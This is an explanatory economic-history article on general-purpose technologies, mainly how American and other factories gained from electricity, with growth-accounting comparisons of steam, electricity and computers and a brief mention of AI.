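# Electricity and other general-purpose technologies: their long-run effects on living standards and public trust, and the comparison with AI

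## What is a general-purpose technology, and how can we tell whether one made people better off?

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across much of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Economic historians usually name three: steam power, electricity, and information and communications technology (computers and the networks that join them). Artificial intelligence may be another. Kishtainy (2025) judges it a likely one in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. It is harder to establish whether such a technology made people better off than whether it spread, because the answer depends on what one measures and on what people would have done without it.

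### The definition and its limits

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in 1995. Such a technology spreads to most sectors and gets better and cheaper over time. As it improves, it also makes research more productive in the industries that use it, a property they called "innovational complementarity." *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes their example of the electric motor, which lowered manufacturers' energy bills and also let engineers design more efficient factories, though other people still had to invent those designs.

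Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw, writing in 1998, drew up four criteria, which David and Wright consider the most carefully developed. The electric motor meets all of them:

- *Wide scope for improvement and elaboration.* Electricity at first served for lighting, streetcars and small motors. Between 1910 and 1920 larger power plants and longer transmission lines made generation much more efficient, and motors went on to drive whole factories.
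- *Applicability across a broad range of uses.* A motor can turn a lathe, lift a load, pump water or drive a fan.
- *Potential for use in a wide variety of products and processes.* Manufacturers built motors into washing machines, refrigerators and vacuum cleaners, and also ran assembly lines with them.
- *Strong complementarities with existing or potential new technologies.* Two things are complementary when each is worth more with the other. A separate motor on every machine was worth more in a single-storey factory with the machines standing in the order of the work, and that layout was hard to achieve while every machine had to sit near a central drive shaft.

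Many technologies meet these criteria. Lipsey and his co-authors counted the waterwheel, railways, lasers, the internet and the factory system, and David and Wright worried that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. The economic historian Alexander Field objected that the cotton gin arguably had large effects despite having only one purpose, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but hardly matters. In a later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey expanded the test to six characteristics, including the absence of close substitutes. The pen fails that requirement because writers can use something else. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey agree that a technology such as the cotton gin can matter a great deal without being general-purpose.

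Bekar and colleagues define general-purpose technologies by their technical traits and leave out economic effects, so a technology can qualify without raising growth or wages. Their example is the laser, which shops, hospitals and observatories all use, but which fitted so well into the existing economy that it caused no great disruption. If the definition required a jump in productivity, nobody could use history to find out whether, or when, general-purpose technologies raise it.

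### From first use to wide use

| Technology | First practical use | Later steps | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | James Watt's patent for an improved engine, 1769 | Liverpool and Manchester railway, 1830; high-pressure engines economical in textile mills, 1840s | Level with water power in Britain in 1830, ahead of it in the United States in the 1860s |
| Electricity | Light bulbs by 1879; generating stations in New York and London at the start of the 1880s | Regional power networks, with much cheaper current after 1914–1917 | Just over 50 percent of power in American manufacturing in 1919, nearly 80 percent in 1929 |
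| Computing | Electronic computers, mid-1940s | Microchip, 1959; microprocessor, 1971 | Under 2 percent of the services that American businesses drew from their equipment in 1979, 18.4 percent in 1992 |

The steam dates come from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003). In 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, Britain had installed only about 160,000 steam horsepower, about 1.5 percent of its capital stock. Much of the delay was due to the engines' heavy coal use. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal for work that took the older Newcomen engine 30 pounds, but that was still too much to compete with a good waterwheel in many places. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century. The early dates for electricity come from a History News Network article on the work of the economic historian Paul David, and the factory shares and the figures for computers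 come from David and Wright.

The table shows the diffusion lag, the time between a technology's first practical use and its wide use. The productivity lag, the time between first practical use and a visible rise in measured productivity growth, can be longer. British steam took about 60 years to match water power, but Crafts estimates that it took about 80 years to have its major effect on productivity. For American electricity, the two lags were nearly the same. After the first generating stations opened, electricity took just under 40 years to supply half of factory power and about 40 years to give its main boost to growth.

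These lags are approximate because their start and end dates are partly a matter of choice. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) gives steam a lag of nearly 100 years by counting from Watt's patent to the third quarter of the nineteenth century, when steam had its greatest effect. The start date can be just as uncertain. Bekar and colleagues write that the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no obvious moment of change in between. Counting from the microprocessor gives a lag about 25 years shorter than counting from the first electronic computers. Comparisons between technologies, including AI, are reliable only to the extent that these dates are chosen consistently.

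### Productivity in one workshop

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Suppose ten joiners with ten machines make 100 chairs a day. The owner buys five more machines and rearranges the workshop floor, and the same ten joiners now make 200. Labour productivity has doubled, from 10 chairs per worker a day to 20. Machines per worker have also risen, from 1 to 1.5. Economists call an increase in equipment and buildings per worker "capital deepening".

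To estimate how much extra machines add to output, economists usually weight the growth of capital by its share of income, which is the part that goes to the owners of equipment and buildings and not to workers. Crafts and Woltjer report that one-third is a good approximation for long-run studies. With that weight, 50 percent more machines would raise the workshop's output by about 14 percent, from 100 chairs to about 114 (1.5 to the power of one-third is 1.145). The rest of the doubling, from 114 chairs to 200, is a further rise of about 75 percent. This is the growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined.

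TFP is a remainder, though, so it includes whatever the economist failed to count. In the workshop, that means the cleverer layout and any improvement in the machines that their number does not reflect. It would also include any error in measuring hours. If the joiners' day had grown from 8 hours to 12, their hourly output would have risen by a third, from 1.25 chairs to 1.67, and an economist who counted workers rather than hours would have attributed the extra output from overtime to technology. In a national economy, TFP also includes economies of scale, the movement of workers and machines to better uses, and errors in the data.

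### Productivity, wages, living standards and trust

The arithmetic doesn't show who benefits from the extra hundred chairs. The owner may keep the gain as profit, the joiners may bargain for higher pay, or rival workshops may force the price down, which would benefit buyers.

According to research by the economic historian Robert Allen that Kishtainy summarises, output per worker rose in the early Industrial Revolution while real wages, meaning pay adjusted for prices, stagnated. Real wages rose in line with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Wages can also jump for reasons that have little to do with machines. American industrial workers earned 50 to 70 percent more per hour after 1920, relative to the general price level, than they had ten years before. David and Wright link the rise most directly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had brought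 in more than a million people a year before 1914. Factories were electrifying at the same time, but it would be a serious mistake to credit electric motors with the whole rise.

Living standards consist of what people can consume and their health, leisure and working conditions, so wages measure only part of them. When Britain cut working hours nationally in 1919, employers' labour costs rose, but workers gained free time that wage indexes don't measure. A country's output can also grow faster than its own people's living standards. British cotton mills exported about half of what they made, and export prices fell steeply, so much of the gain went to foreign customers. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of the Contribution of a New Technology*, cites an estimate by the historian Knick Harley that the growth of cotton textiles was worth a little over 11 percent of British income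 in 1841. Without a correction for falling export prices, the figure would have been 25 percent.

Public trust is another outcome, separate from these. It is people's willingness to rely on a technology, the firms that supply it, or the bodies that regulate it. Economic statistics don't measure it. A household may buy electricity every day and still distrust its supplier, and a town's residents may fear a machine that has already raised their wages. One bad accident may also damage trust within a week, while raising national productivity takes years of investment.

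### Three kinds of evidence

Growth accounting extends the workshop sum to a whole economy. Economists divide output growth into contributions from labour, capital and TFP, and with enough data they can single out the part that came through steam engines or computers. This measures the technology's contribution to the growth that actually took place, not how much slower growth would have been without it, which is much harder to estimate, as Crafts stresses in his study of steam. Investors who could not have bought steam engines would have bought something else, which would also have produced output.

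Social saving is the extra cost society would bear if it had to get the same service from the older technology. In an example from *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010), a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, so the social saving is $2 million. Robert Fogel devised the method in the 1960s to estimate what the American economy would have lost if it had no railways and freight had gone by water instead. His method leaves out the normal return on money invested in railways, because that money could have earned the same return elsewhere, whereas growth accounting counts that return as part of the railways' contribution.

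The social saving is calculated as if people would have bought just as much at the old price. Usually they would have bought less, so it overstates what they gained. Economists prefer consumer surplus, the difference between what a good is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. Leunig compares the two measures for a good on which people spend the same total whatever its price. If the price halves, the rise in consumer surplus is 69 percent of the social saving; if the price falls to a tenth, it is only 26 percent. The overstatement is therefore largest for the inventions that cut costs most. The social saving can also understate the gain when a new service offers something the old one could not. No stagecoach or canal boat offered the speed of a train at any price, so a calculation based on their cost leaves out the value of that speed. Both social saving and growth accounting also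 miss most spillovers, the gains that users receive beyond what they pay for.

The remaining approach is to compare places or firms that got the technology earlier with similar ones that got it later. If the two groups were alike beforehand, the later difference between them is a fair measure of the local effect. *Transportation Costs and the Spatial Organization of Economic Activity* (Redding and Turner, 2014) finds that studies of roads, railways and subways have produced credible estimates of this kind for population density, land rents and output. But almost none of those studies can separate new activity from activity that merely moved. If a town gains a railway and 50 jobs, all from the town next door, comparing the two towns will show a gap of 100 jobs even though the country has gained none. Redding and Turner report that in the few studies that can separate the two effects, relocation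 is often about as important as growth.

Estimating a national total from such comparisons is even harder. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) point out in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* that the railway network may have affected every American county, directly or indirectly, so there is no unaffected county to use as a comparison. They instead estimated how much the network changed each county's access to markets, and had to rely on a theory of trade to estimate the effect on agriculture as a whole.

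## Why did factories take decades to gain from electricity?

American manufacturers began to drive machines with electric motors in the early 1880s, but their productivity grew slowly until 1919 and then very fast for ten years. Paul David's 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" gave the best-known explanation (a dynamo is an electric generator). At the time, economists were puzzling over Robert Solow's remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David argued that motors by themselves saved factories little, that the large gains came once manufacturers had redesigned their factories around them, and that the owners of working steam plants had good reasons to put that off. Recent studies of counties and individual factories support much of this, but they find that factories with access to cheap electricity gained much sooner than the national figures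 suggest.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used accounts from people who took part in the change to describe how factories were powered. In a steam-age factory, a single engine or waterwheel usually drove every machine. It turned iron or steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these to shorter countershafts, and the countershafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts carried power between floors through holes in the ceiling, which could also let fire spread. A large plant often had thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of oil drips that workers had to fill. The whole network turned from morning until night, however few machines were working, and turning it took between one-third and three-quarters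 of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

The first factories to use electric power kept nearly all of the layout they had used with steam. Motors usually had less than one horsepower until 1885, when Frank Sprague introduced reliable larger ones. A manufacturer could now replace the steam engine with a motor at the end of the same shaft. In 1895 a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, had one motor in the basement driving 1,200 looms with current from a dam upriver. The mill gained access to distant water power, but its weavers still worked on the same floor in the same way. Factories that needed a lot of power and had no dam nearby had little reason to switch, because large steam engines were fairly efficient and the young electric utilities charged too much for large amounts of current or could not supply it.

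During the 1890s some manufacturers adopted group drive, in which one motor turns a short shaft that powers several machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors across perhaps 40 workshops. Each workshop could stop its motor when it had no work, or run at night without turning the shafts in the rest of the plant. A broken shaft stopped only one group of machines. The short shafts could also point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward with belts.

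Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so this saved at most 0.75 percent of total cost. Devine estimates that the full cost of driving machinery, including the equipment and its upkeep, was less than a tenth of production cost and probably closer to a twentieth. Because even eliminating that cost would have saved so little, electricity could change manufacturing only by changing how people worked.

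Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, made that possible. It usually cost more to install than group drive, in which one motor runs several machines. Machines in a group rarely all run at full load together, so a shared motor needs only enough power for their average load and a safety margin, while an individual motor must meet its machine's peak load. The motors for unit drive therefore often had, together, five to seven times the capacity of a single motor for the same group. But unit drive eliminated the shafts, so manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work and move materials forward from one to the next. Cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had hung, and more light reached the floor. Operators could hold a steady speed, which slipping belts had prevented, and a broken motor stopped only one machine.

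Some early users reported large gains. The United States Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor who had collected such reports, told fellow engineers that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Devine points out that those who spoke at engineering meetings were probably well ahead of ordinary practice, so their figures are better evidence of what a successful conversion could achieve than of the average result.

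The last step in David's account was to build single-storey factories laid out for the flow of materials. Their roofs no longer carried heavy shafting, so they could be lighter and cheaper. David and Wright cite surveys from the period in which factories saved on handling because goods no longer travelled back and forth between departments. The earlier change from water to steam had required nothing comparable. Devine notes that manufacturers who bought steam engines kept the same shafts and belts, and that they chose steam mainly for its cost and its availability away from rivers and in dry seasons.

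### Why owners kept their steam plants

The new building, the new machines and the new way of working are complementary investments, which a technology needs before it delivers its full benefit. They cost far more than the motors. David and Wright argue that electrification was slow before the 1920s largely because replacing a plant that still worked was unprofitable.

Suppose a steam-driven factory spends 50 cents on labour and 40 cents on materials and fuel for each pair of shoes. An electric factory would spend the same on materials and fuel but only 35 cents on labour. Building a new factory of either kind adds 20 cents a pair in interest and wear. A newcomer would choose electricity, because his total cost would be 95 cents a pair instead of $1.10 with steam. An established owner has already paid for his building and steam engine, and he cannot get the money back by scrapping them. Staying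 with steam costs him 90 cents a pair and switching would cost 95, so it makes sense to keep the engine until the old plant wears out or the difference in running costs grows.

Devine's evidence fits this reasoning. Utilities found it harder to sell power to factories that already generated their own than to firms putting up new buildings, because few manufacturers would write off working equipment early. Many owners added motors to the plant they had, and group drive suited them because it let them keep much of the old machinery. Group drive also had serious defenders for a long time. As late as 1926, an engineer at General Electric wrote that it was hard to say which system was better without knowing all the conditions in a factory, although unit drive seemed by then to predominate in new installations.

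Factory owners who wanted unit drive, with a separate motor for each machine, could not always buy suitable machines. In 1901 toolmakers did not generally build machine tools to connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their products, but a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors only as a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, and utilities increasingly supplied alternating current after 1895, but operators could not easily vary the speed of these motors. This mattered less once manufacturers had begun to use specialised machines that did one job at nearly one speed.

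The supply of power was a separate obstacle. In 1909 factories generated their own current for 64 percent of their motor capacity, so a manufacturer who wanted electricity often had to pay for a small power station as well as motors. By 1919 utilities supplied the current for 57 percent. They had begun to use steam turbines, which cost much less per unit of power at larger sizes, and had merged small local systems so that one large station could serve many customers. According to David and Wright, state regulation also helped by freeing the utilities from most control by town governments, and investors put money into holding companies that ran whole regional networks. These changes helped bring down the price of power after 1914–1917.

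Cheap power from central stations lowered manufacturers' running costs a little and spared them the cost of a boiler house and generators. Small firms gained most from not having to build their own power plants. Many had rented space in large buildings where the landlord supplied power from a turning shaft, and they could now afford electricity for the first time. Some utilities also offered expertise. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation free of charge, because changing motors did not automatically make a factory more productive.

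### The surge of the 1920s and the price of labour

Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899 and 25 percent in 1909. Productivity rose sharply in the 1920s, as the motors' share climbed from about half to nearly four-fifths. Between 1919 and 1929 manufacturers increased their output by 64 percent with 5 percent fewer hours of work and 8 percent more capital, according to estimates by the economist John Kendrick that Devine reproduces. If capital has a weight of one-third, the changes in labor and capital almost cancel out, so nearly all of the extra output counts as growth in TFP, at a little over 5 percent a year. In the three decades before, TFP in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year.

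David and Wright argue that such a jump must have had a cause common to most of industry. They borrow the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between "yeast" growth, which raises productivity in all industries together, and "mushroom" growth, which springs up here and there for unrelated reasons. Growth in the 1920s looks like yeast, because it sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already been growing exceptionally fast.

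The use of capital is also evidence of electricity's role. In Kendrick's estimates, output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in ten years. Factories without shafts needed less equipment and lighter buildings, and they got more out of both because materials moved faster and repairs stopped fewer machines. David and Wright find that output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most, and that this association grew stronger during the decade. The association doesn't prove that electrification caused the gains, because manufacturing was changing in other ways too. Henry Ford had perfected his assembly line just before the First World War and described it openly to other manufacturers, who copied it during the same years. Chemical manufacturers were adopting continuous processes. David and Wright treat these changes as part of electrification,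 since motors and electrical controls made them work better, but they could reasonably be counted as separate causes.

The second cause, in their account, was that labour became more expensive after mass immigration ended. Employers began to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer. Steady workers were more valuable in an electrified factory, where a mistake at one machine could hold up all the others. Unit drive also let individual workers specialise more and rely more on their own judgement.

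Across industries, output per worker and output per unit of capital tended to rise together. If employers had simply replaced expensive workers with machines, output per worker should have risen most in the industries where output per unit of capital did worst. David and Wright conclude that reorganisation made both labour and capital more productive.

Higher wages could also have sped up electrification. Suppose that wages in the shoe trade rise by 60 percent while other prices stay the same. Shoes from the old steam factory now cost $1.20 a pair to make, and shoes from a new electric factory cost $1.16, including the cost of building it. The owner of the steam factory would now save money by replacing it, although he was right to keep it when wages were lower. Any division of the credit between electricity and wages is therefore partly arbitrary.

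David and Wright (2003) compare the American experience with those of Britain and Japan in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, a longer version of their essay. The table shows annual TFP growth in manufacturing, in percent.

| Country | Before the surge | During the surge | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2 (1909–1919) | 5.3 (1919–1929) | Slightly under 2 (1929–1937) |
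| Japan | 2.2 (1908–1920) | 4.3 (1920–1930) | 2.2 (1930–1938) |
| Britain | 0.6 (1873–1913) | 1.9 (1924–1937) | |

Britain shows how much the supply of power mattered. Most of its utilities were small and local until Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and engineers built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. Manufacturing productivity grew faster in 1929–1937 than in 1924–1929. British factories started electrifying later than American ones but were about as electrified by the end of the 1930s. British manufacturers could copy methods that American firms had taken decades to work out.

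Britain's experience also shows that expensive labour does not guarantee a surge in productivity. Between 1913 and 1924, real labour costs in manufacturing rose by about 4.5 percent a year in both Britain and the United States, yet productivity growth increased much less in Britain. Britain had lost export markets and had an overvalued currency, so its manufacturers had less reason to build new factories. David and Wright also suggest that American firms had more experience coping with high wages, and that American high schools produced workers who could quickly learn one new routine after another.

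By 1930, Japan's factories were even more fully electrified than America's. Many Japanese weaving sheds were too small for a steam engine, so the electric motor let them go straight from hand looms to power looms. Part of the Japanese gain therefore came from mechanising work that American factories had mechanised long before. The timing of the gain is also less certain than it appears in the table. The Japanese figures come from the economist Ryoshin Minami, and an older set of estimates shows slower manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s than in the years before or after. David and Wright prefer Minami's figures because he corrects for hours worked and for how fully factories used their equipment.

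### Quick gains near cheap power

We cannot use national figures to distinguish between two explanations of the delay, because both would produce a flat line followed by a surge. Factories with electricity may have needed decades to learn how to use it, or they may have gained quickly while most other factories had no electricity at a price worth paying.

In *Powering Up Productivity* (2020), Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues looked for places where electricity was cheap early. Hydroelectric stations produced much cheaper current than most coal-fired ones, but utilities could not at first send it far at a reasonable cost. Factories near a large dam therefore had an advantage, especially in industries that used a lot of power. The economists collected census figures for 142 industries in 134 urban areas from 1890 to 1940, covering a third to a half of American manufacturing in most years.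 They measured each industry's need for power by its horsepower per unit of output in 1890, before factories had electrified. They counted a county as close to hydropower if its centre was within 70 kilometres of a large station.

As an invented example, suppose that by 1920 output per worker near a dam had risen by 30 percent in flour milling, which needed a lot of power, and by 15 percent in a trade that needed little. Far from any dam, the rises were 20 and 15 percent. The gap between the two trades was 15 points near the dam and 5 points elsewhere, so the estimated effect of cheap electricity is 10 points. This comparison removes the effect of a good harbour that helps every industry in a county, and of a new machine that helps millers everywhere.

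Fiszbein and colleagues compared an industry at the 75th percentile of power use with one at the 25th. Being near hydropower gave the heavier user an advantage in productivity growth of about 4 percent by 1900 and 10 to 11 percent by 1920, and the gain lasted until 1940. There was no such advantage in 1880, and it disappeared beyond about 70 kilometres, the distance at which factories stopped getting cheaper power. Both findings make it less likely that dams happened to stand where industries that used a lot of power would have done well anyway.

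When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared industries across the whole sample, they found no clear gain until 1930. This reconciles their findings with the older ones. If a tenth of an industry's factories are near a dam and raise their output per worker by 10 percent, the industry's average rises by only 1 percent, which is easy to miss. The national average rises noticeably only once cheap power has reached most of the country.

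They conclude that the main barrier was the price or absence of electricity, not the difficulty of reorganising production. Inventors took up electricity well before the 1920s. By 1895 a tenth of American manufacturing patents concerned it in some way. In Columbia, South Carolina, the riverbank was too steep for a new textile mill to use water power directly, so General Electric designed alternating-current motors for it that were at least six times as powerful as any the company had made before. The mill was running on them in 1894. Industries near the dams that used a lot of power also reorganised early. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, they had more capital per worker and a different mix of workers.

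The economists' evidence is weaker for 1900 than for 1920. At the turn of the century, motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power nationally, so a 4 percent gain near hydropower is surprisingly large unless factories there were far ahead of others in using motors. The economists have no figures for electricity use by industry and county before 1920. They also took the dams' locations from a 1912 map, which includes stations that did not exist in 1900. When they instead used a list of 44 stations from 1900, the results were much noisier, and gains appeared by 1920.

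The gains near hydropower did not go equally to all workers. Labour's share of output fell, although only the 1920 figure is statistically significant. Manufacturers employed relatively fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled production workers. On average, electrification created more jobs than it destroyed, but the new jobs tended to pay less. Output and employment both grew where firms were small, but where firms were large, productivity rose without any growth in employment, perhaps because firms with fewer competitors used the cheaper power to widen their profit margins and expanded less.

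### What happened inside individual factories

County totals do not show what happened when a particular factory switched to electricity. The original census returns for most of this period no longer exist, so Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, tracked 714 cotton mills using the reports of North Carolina's Department of Labor and Printing, which listed individual factories between 1905 and 1926. The share of these mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926.

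Electrified mills were more productive than others, but this may be because well-run mills bought motors sooner. Damron therefore compared how each mill changed after it electrified with how mills that did not electrify changed over the same years. Relative to that group, output rose by about 13 percent, output per worker by 10 percent and TFP by 9 percent. He also found that mills with higher output per worker were no more likely than others to electrify next, which makes good management a less likely explanation. His estimates could still be misleading if mills changed managers in the same year they electrified.

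The electrified mills had about 12 percent more horsepower and 6 or 7 percent more spindles per worker. The extra power and spindles explain little of the gain, since TFP rose almost as much as output per worker. The mills also did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth. Damron infers that they had arranged their machines better. This is plausible, but the reports do not describe any mill's floor plan.

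Another of Damron's comparisons supports David's account more directly. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 10 percent more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined it with steam or water produced hardly any more. This comparison is between different mills, so the fully electric ones may have been better in other ways. But we would expect this pattern if old shafts and engines kept a mill from gaining much from its motors.

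Damron's findings on pay only partly agree with those from the hydropower counties. Electrification raised the wages of the best-paid men in a cotton mill by about 4.5 percent and those of the best-paid women by about 3 percent, while the lowest wages for either sex did not change. Damron suggests that better layouts reduced the need for unskilled workers to carry materials, which by one 1934 estimate took over 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill. So electricity in these mills favoured skilled workers, whereas Fiszbein and colleagues found fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled workers. The two findings can both be true, because a factory can employ fewer craftsmen and still pay more to those whose skills it needs, and neither study measures skill directly.

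Damron matched 1,140 non-textile factories that reported in both 1915 and 1920. When these electrified, output per worker rose by about a quarter, but average pay rose by only about a sixth. In the full set of non-textile factories, labour's share of output was nearly 4 percentage points lower in electrified plants. Among the matched factories, the fall was under 2 points and could be due to chance, so the fall in labour's share is less certain than the rise in pay.

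Given these gains, it is odd that so many owners waited. Damron's records point to three obstacles.

Owners had money tied up in older equipment. Steam-powered mills were about 8 percentage points more likely than water-powered mills to have electrified by the next report. A water-powered mill cost little to run once someone had paid for its dam and wheel, so its owner saved less by switching. New mills had no such investment, and after 1915 the great majority opened with electricity. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 opened without it, and three of those had taken over an existing factory.

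Financing was also hard to get in the South, where banks and capital markets were poorly developed. In 1915 factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those with a single owner. The difference shrinks to 9 points within the same industry and to 3 points among factories with similar amounts of capital. Corporate status seems to have mattered mainly because corporations had more money to invest, though firms may also have incorporated because they planned to invest.

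Distance from power was the remaining obstacle. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those over 70 kilometres away, but factories in between were no more likely to have it than the most distant ones. Five of the 19 late mills without electricity stood in towns where no other mill had it. Once the lines arrived, a region of new mills could overtake an older one in its use of electricity. In 1929 North Carolina's cotton mills bought 77 percent of their power as electricity, compared with 41 percent in Massachusetts, where the industry was much older.

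### How much of the forty-year delay remains

Nationally, the delay was as long as David said. Nobody disputes the figures for electricity's share of factory power, and a nationwide comparison of industries in Fiszbein and colleagues' data also shows late gains. But the evidence no longer supports the idea that a factory with electricity usually needed decades to benefit from it. North Carolina's mills gained within the two decades that Damron studied, and industries that used a lot of power and were near hydropower showed clear gains by 1920. Much of the delay came from factories that had not electrified because they had no power line, could not raise the money, or had a steam plant or waterwheel that still worked.

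It is less clear how difficult reorganisation was. Fiszbein and colleagues have only one total for each industry in each county, so they cannot tell whether old factories near dams converted quickly or new ones took over their business. Replacement by new factories would fit David's account well, since they had no old plant to protect. Damron's comparison of partly and fully electric mills suggests that owners who kept their old equipment gained little, which also supports his account.

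The measured gains of individual factories are too small to explain the productivity growth of the 1920s by themselves. Electricity's share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points in that decade. If a quarter of all factories had switched, and each had raised its output per worker by a quarter, as Damron's matched factories did, output per worker in manufacturing would have risen by about 6 percent. Output per hour actually rose by 72 percent. The rest must have come from other causes, such as the assembly line and the changes in hiring, or from factories that already had electricity and learned to use it better. Damron counts a factory as electric from its first motor, so he cannot measure what a later move from group drive to unit drive added. Devine's evidence suggests that this move became common only around the 1920s, after toolmakers had redesigned their machines and utilities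 had extended their lines. If electrified factories did have to wait decades for part of the benefit, the most likely reason is that unit drive took that long to spread.

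## How much did steam, electricity and computers add to growth?

In the best-known estimates, steam never added much more than 0.4 percentage points a year to British growth. Electricity added about 0.6 points a year to American growth between 1899 and 1929, and computers added about 0.7 points a year from 1974 to 1990 and nearly 1.9 in the late 1990s. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts made the estimates for steam and electricity, using essentially the same method that the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had used for computers. Crafts' figure for electricity rises to about 1.0 in the 1920s, but most of that comes from a single estimate of spillovers. Later work on more industries and more countries suggests that electricity was one source of growth among many.

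### The growth accounting equation

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), Crafts adapted Oliner and Sichel's equation so that he could compare the three technologies:

Output growth = (s × k) + (γ × a) + (β × k) + the contributions of labour and all other capital + TFP growth in the rest of the economy

The three terms with letters are the contribution of the new technology:

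- *s × k is capital deepening in the new equipment.* The stock of equipment grows by k percent a year, and its owners receive a share s of national income. American businesses' stock of computer hardware grew by 28.8 percent a year between 1974 and 1990, but its owners received only 1.0 percent of national income, so hardware added 0.29 percentage points a year.
- *γ × a is TFP growth in making the equipment.* TFP in the equipment industry grows by a percent a year, and the industry's output equals a share γ of the economy's. TFP in computer manufacturing grew by 11.4 percent a year in the same period. With a share of 1.1 percent, that added 0.13 points.
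- *β × k is the spillover to users.* For every 1 percent of growth in the equipment, output rises by a further β percent that the owners' income does not reflect.

A new technology starts with small shares, so even very fast improvement adds little to national growth at first.

Crafts had no direct measure of TFP in supplying steam power, so he inferred it from the falling cost of that power. If wages and coal prices stay the same and power gets cheaper, suppliers must be getting more power from the same inputs. In 1870, one horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill £7.9 a year in 1900 prices, including coal, labour, interest and wear. By 1910 it cost £4.0, a saving of £3.9. Multiplied by the 9.659 million horsepower counted in 1907, the saving comes to £37.67 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

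The first term of the equation is the growth in steam horsepower per worker, 3.9 percent a year, multiplied by the engine owners' share of national income, 2.2 percent, which gives 0.09 percentage points a year. Adding the second term brings the contribution of stationary engines to 0.14 points a year. The calculation assumes that other users saved as much as a mill in a district with cheap coal. It also values every horsepower in use in 1907 at the 1870 cost, although people would have used less steam power at that cost.

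In 1978, G. N. von Tunzelmann had made a similar calculation for James Watt's steam engine. He estimated that without it, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower. Steam supplied 35,000 of the country's 170,000 horsepower that year, while water supplied 120,000, and the older Newcomen engine could have done the work of Watt's engine by burning more coal.

### The three technologies compared

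The table gives, in percentage points a year, Crafts' estimates for steam and electricity and his summary of Oliner and Sichel's estimates for computers. The steam figures come from the published version of his study, which adds steamships to stationary engines and railways. *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) reproduces these figures.

| Technology | Period | More equipment | TFP in supplying it | Spillovers | Total |
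|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.004 | 0.005 | no estimate | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 0.00 | no estimate | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.16 | 0.04 | no estimate | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.20 | 0.21 | no estimate | 0.41 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.15 | 0.16 | no estimate | 0.31 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
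| Computers, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.52 | 0.17 | no estimate | 0.69 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.57 | 0.24 | no estimate | 0.79 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.36 | 0.50 | no estimate | 1.86 |

Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding. "Computers" includes software and communication equipment. The steam rows count equipment per worker, while the others count all equipment, but this makes little difference. In *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2002) estimated electricity's contribution to output per worker at 0.54 points for 1899–1929, instead of 0.56.

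Steam's contribution to growth came late and stayed modest partly because few industries used it. Even in 1870, almost half of British steam power was in mining and cotton textiles, while farming and most services hardly used any. Steam engines also improved much more slowly than computers. They became no cheaper between 1800 and about 1830, and the yearly cost of a horsepower did not fall by more than half until 1870.

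The annual rates understate steam's long-run importance, because its contribution lasted so long. In total, steam contributed about 25 percentage points of growth between 1830 and 1910. Computers contributed about the same between 1974 and 2000, and electricity about 17 points between 1899 and 1929. All three technologies kept contributing after these periods, so these are not final totals.

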